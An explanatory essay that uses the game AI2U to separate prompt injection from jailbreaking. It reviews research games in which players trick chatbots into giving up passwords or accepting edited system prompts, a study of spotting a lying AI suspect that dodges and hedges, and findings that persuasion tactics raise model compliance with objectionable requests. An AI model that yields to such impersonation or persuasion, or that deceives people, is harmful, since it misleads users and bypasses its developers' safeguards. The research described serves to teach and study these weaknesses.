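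People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer, complained of seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking, and according to Real Python, a site for programmers, the security project OWASP classes jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. But a player of AI2U who got the model to forget about being a catgirl and help with French homework would have overridden AlterStaff's instructions without jailbreaking the model, because Google doesn't train its models to refuse such requests.

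### One request and three barriers

Suppose a player tells Eddie, "It's stopped raining. Unlock the door and we'll go and feed the ducks." This might fail because of her role, the game's code, or the model's training and the filters around it.

The barrier that players notice is the character's role. If Eddie's character instructions say that she fears losing the player but will go out with someone she trusts, the model is playing her well when she agrees after a friendly hour. If they say that she must never open the door and she agrees anyway because of the ducks, the model has departed from its instructions, perhaps because it gave too much weight to the latest remark. In both cases the player has only talked to a character, whereas a player who posed as AlterStaff and announced new rules for the model would be attempting prompt injection.

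The line between the two is blurry for the model. David C explains that current language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data, because they process both as text and predict what comes next. The player who convinced the 2023 catgirl that she had dementia was persuading a character in the story, but also adding a fact about her that competed with whatever the developers had written.

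Even if Eddie agrees, the game's code still has to open the door. In May 2024, AlterStaff had to stop the catgirl from injuring players through walls, stop players from collecting items through doors, and get the witch to walk into her own secret room. The witch probably gives away her item too early because the code fails to block it.

David C recommends that developers of serious applications rely on this kind of barrier. They can't count on a model to ignore every malicious instruction, so ordinary code should limit what the system can do after the model has been fooled. No player could talk their way through a door that opens only for someone carrying the key, but such a door would spoil AI2U.

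The model isn't trained to refuse talk of feeding ducks. AlterStaff's word filter might still block it, given the filter's history with "butter", and voice recognition might mishear "ducks". The training would matter if the player asked Eddie for help with a real crime. An infatuated catgirl might be delighted to help, but the model might refuse because its developer had trained it to. Getting past that refusal would be a jailbreak, even if Eddie never let the player out.

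### Games about fooling a chatbot

Some researchers have built games to teach people how this sort of manipulation works. *Cracking Aegis* (Fu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that resembles AI2U, with a proud AI system called Aegis in place of the captor. The player investigates an abandoned nuclear research laboratory, pretends to be its missing chief scientist, and has to talk Aegis into giving up passwords, surveillance footage and other private information. The researchers hope that people who have tried running a con will be better at noticing one.

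Fu and colleagues explain how their program turns a player's words into events, the step that AlterStaff has said least about. The program sends each remark to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns four labelled pieces of text: guidance for the player, Aegis's reply, and the numbers of any clue to display and any scene to switch to. In the data centre, for example, the instructions link a clue to the moment when Aegis reveals a password. The model therefore determines whether the player has been convincing, and the program acts on the numbers the model returns.

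The developers also set the difficulty by rewriting the model's instructions. Early testers found Aegis too easy to persuade, so the developers gave her a history with impostors and told the model that she "requires players to use strategy and persuasive tactics". Testers also found her rude, so the developers told the model to keep her arrogant but polite.

Twenty-two people took part in the full study, and 21 finished the game as designed, after an average of 34 exchanges. Nineteen players made up personal stories, including one about a pink Mini Cooper with Hello Kitty stickers. Twenty gave Aegis direct orders. One player claimed that a robber had him at gunpoint and that he would die if he couldn't find his iPad.

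We can't tell which of these lies worked best. Fu and colleagues counted how often players used each tactic but didn't analyse how effective it was, because the model's replies vary at random. They also designed the game so that nobody would get completely stuck, so the high completion rate doesn't show that the players were unusually persuasive.

The study didn't measure learning either. It relied on game logs and interviews, with no tests before and after play and no comparison group. Players said that the game reminded them of phone scams and that they intended to choose better passwords. But during play, interviewers had asked them what real-life situations each scenario brought to mind, which invites such answers. Fourteen of the 22 players clicked the link in a phishing email inside the game, and at least two of them had found it suspicious but clicked anyway because it was part of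 the game. People may be more or less careful in a game than they are at work.

*Prompt Override* (Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2025) lets the player edit a language model's instructions directly. The player is a novice hacker who works with KARMA, a rogue language model, to bring down a criminal corporation. A second model plays the corporation's operating system, and the player edits exposed fragments of its system prompt, for example to say that the administrator's password is "hello". The model accepts or rejects each edit according to hidden rules. If a rule forbids assigning a password directly, the player might instead write that all users share an existing password. The missions mostly consist of getting access to particular files this way.

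Gallotta and colleagues present the game as a way to learn about prompt injection. Unlike AI2U, it lets players see a system prompt at work, but an outside attacker usually can't edit the system prompt and has to slip instructions into ordinary input. The researchers describe a demonstration and report no participants or measurements, so it is unclear whether players learn from the game or enjoy it.

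*What Victims Take Away* (2026) studies a prompt-injection game in which players could reuse attacks that others had made on them. It separates how a reply reads from how the game scored it, much as Eddie's promise to open the door differs from the door opening. Players' choices followed the score, which suggests they were learning which attacks worked in that game, although they could copy a successful attack without knowing why it succeeded.

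### Catching a chatbot in a lie

Players of AI2U also have to judge whether the captor means what she says. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this problem by giving players a fictional crime and two AI suspects, both played by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One suspect was told to tell the truth and the other was allowed to lie. Players could ask each suspect up to four questions before deciding which one to shut off.

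At an Italian-language science festival, players identified the deceitful AI in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. If we treat the games as independent, luck alone would produce a result that far from half less than 1% of the time, so players probably could tell the suspects apart, but they got only about one more game right in every fifteen than they would have by guessing. Asking more questions didn't reliably help. Players who directly accused a suspect were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't, perhaps because an accusation gives the liar a chance to deny it convincingly.

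The deceitful suspect asked questions back three times as often as the truthful one, and hedged in about 30% of its answers, compared with 17%. A simple statistical classifier using features like these picked the liar 75.6% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, since the researchers trained the classifier on labelled examples from the same set of games, while festival visitors had no training. Still, many players were checking alibis and timestamps when they would have done better to notice who was dodging questions. AI2U players would find this comparison harder to make because they have no truthful version of Eddie to compare with the deceitful one.

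Candussio and colleagues measured detection, not learning or enjoyment. They think RogueAI is useful for teaching because, after each game, players find out which suspect could lie and can reread the conversation. They may well be right, but to test this they would have to check whether people who had seen one reveal did better in a new case than people who hadn't.

### Persuasion with a control group

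These games don't show whether a persuasive request works better than a plain one, but an experiment has compared the two using requests meant to test models' safeguards. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that familiar tactics for persuading people raised three recent models' average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

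The lower figure is a good reason to distrust stories about winning arguments with chatbots, since the models often complied without any persuasion. By these averages, more than two-thirds of the compliance in the persuasion condition would have happened anyway. (The researchers had chosen requests that models sometimes refused and sometimes granted, so neither figure is a general rate at which chatbots break their rules.)

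According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, newer models appear harder to persuade than those the team tested earlier. This is probably true, but Meincke and colleagues point out that the earlier study also used an easier request, so we can't attribute the whole difference to better models.

Eddie also may not show the same increase. The experiment tested requests that models' developers had trained them to refuse, whereas Eddie refuses to open the door because AlterStaff asked the model to play a character who refuses. A tactic that works on one kind of refusal could fail on the other. But the experiment makes it more plausible that rapport with a captor has some effect, since it shows that social cues in a message can change what a model does.

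### Whether the model feels anything

One player of *Cracking Aegis* pretended to be in pain, and later explained that Aegis might not want her to suffer and would therefore have to tell her the truth. Fu and colleagues recorded only what players typed, how Aegis answered and what the players said about it, and Meincke and colleagues recorded how far models complied. Neither study's data can show whether a model felt sympathy or had merely learned how sympathetic people respond, because either could produce the same answers.

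Meincke and colleagues think learned patterns are the most plausible explanation. Models train on a great deal of human writing, in which people repeatedly respond to social pressure, and then on feedback from people who reward polite, cooperative answers. A model could learn to yield without having anything like the feeling that makes a person yield.

The researchers also describe the models as lacking subjective experience. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that the models "obviously" have no lived or shared experience. They may be right, but this is an assumption rather than a finding, because compliance rates can't show whether a model has feelings.

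The games provide even weaker evidence of feelings, because the developers decided in advance which emotions the characters would express. RogueAI's instructions tell both suspects that their survival depends on convincing the detective, so a suspect that begs to stay switched on is playing its assigned part. AlterStaff advertises AI2U's captors as "desperate to keep you by their side". If AlterStaff rewrote Eddie as a landlady eager to be rid of her tenant, the same model would probably be just as convincing when it told the player to leave.
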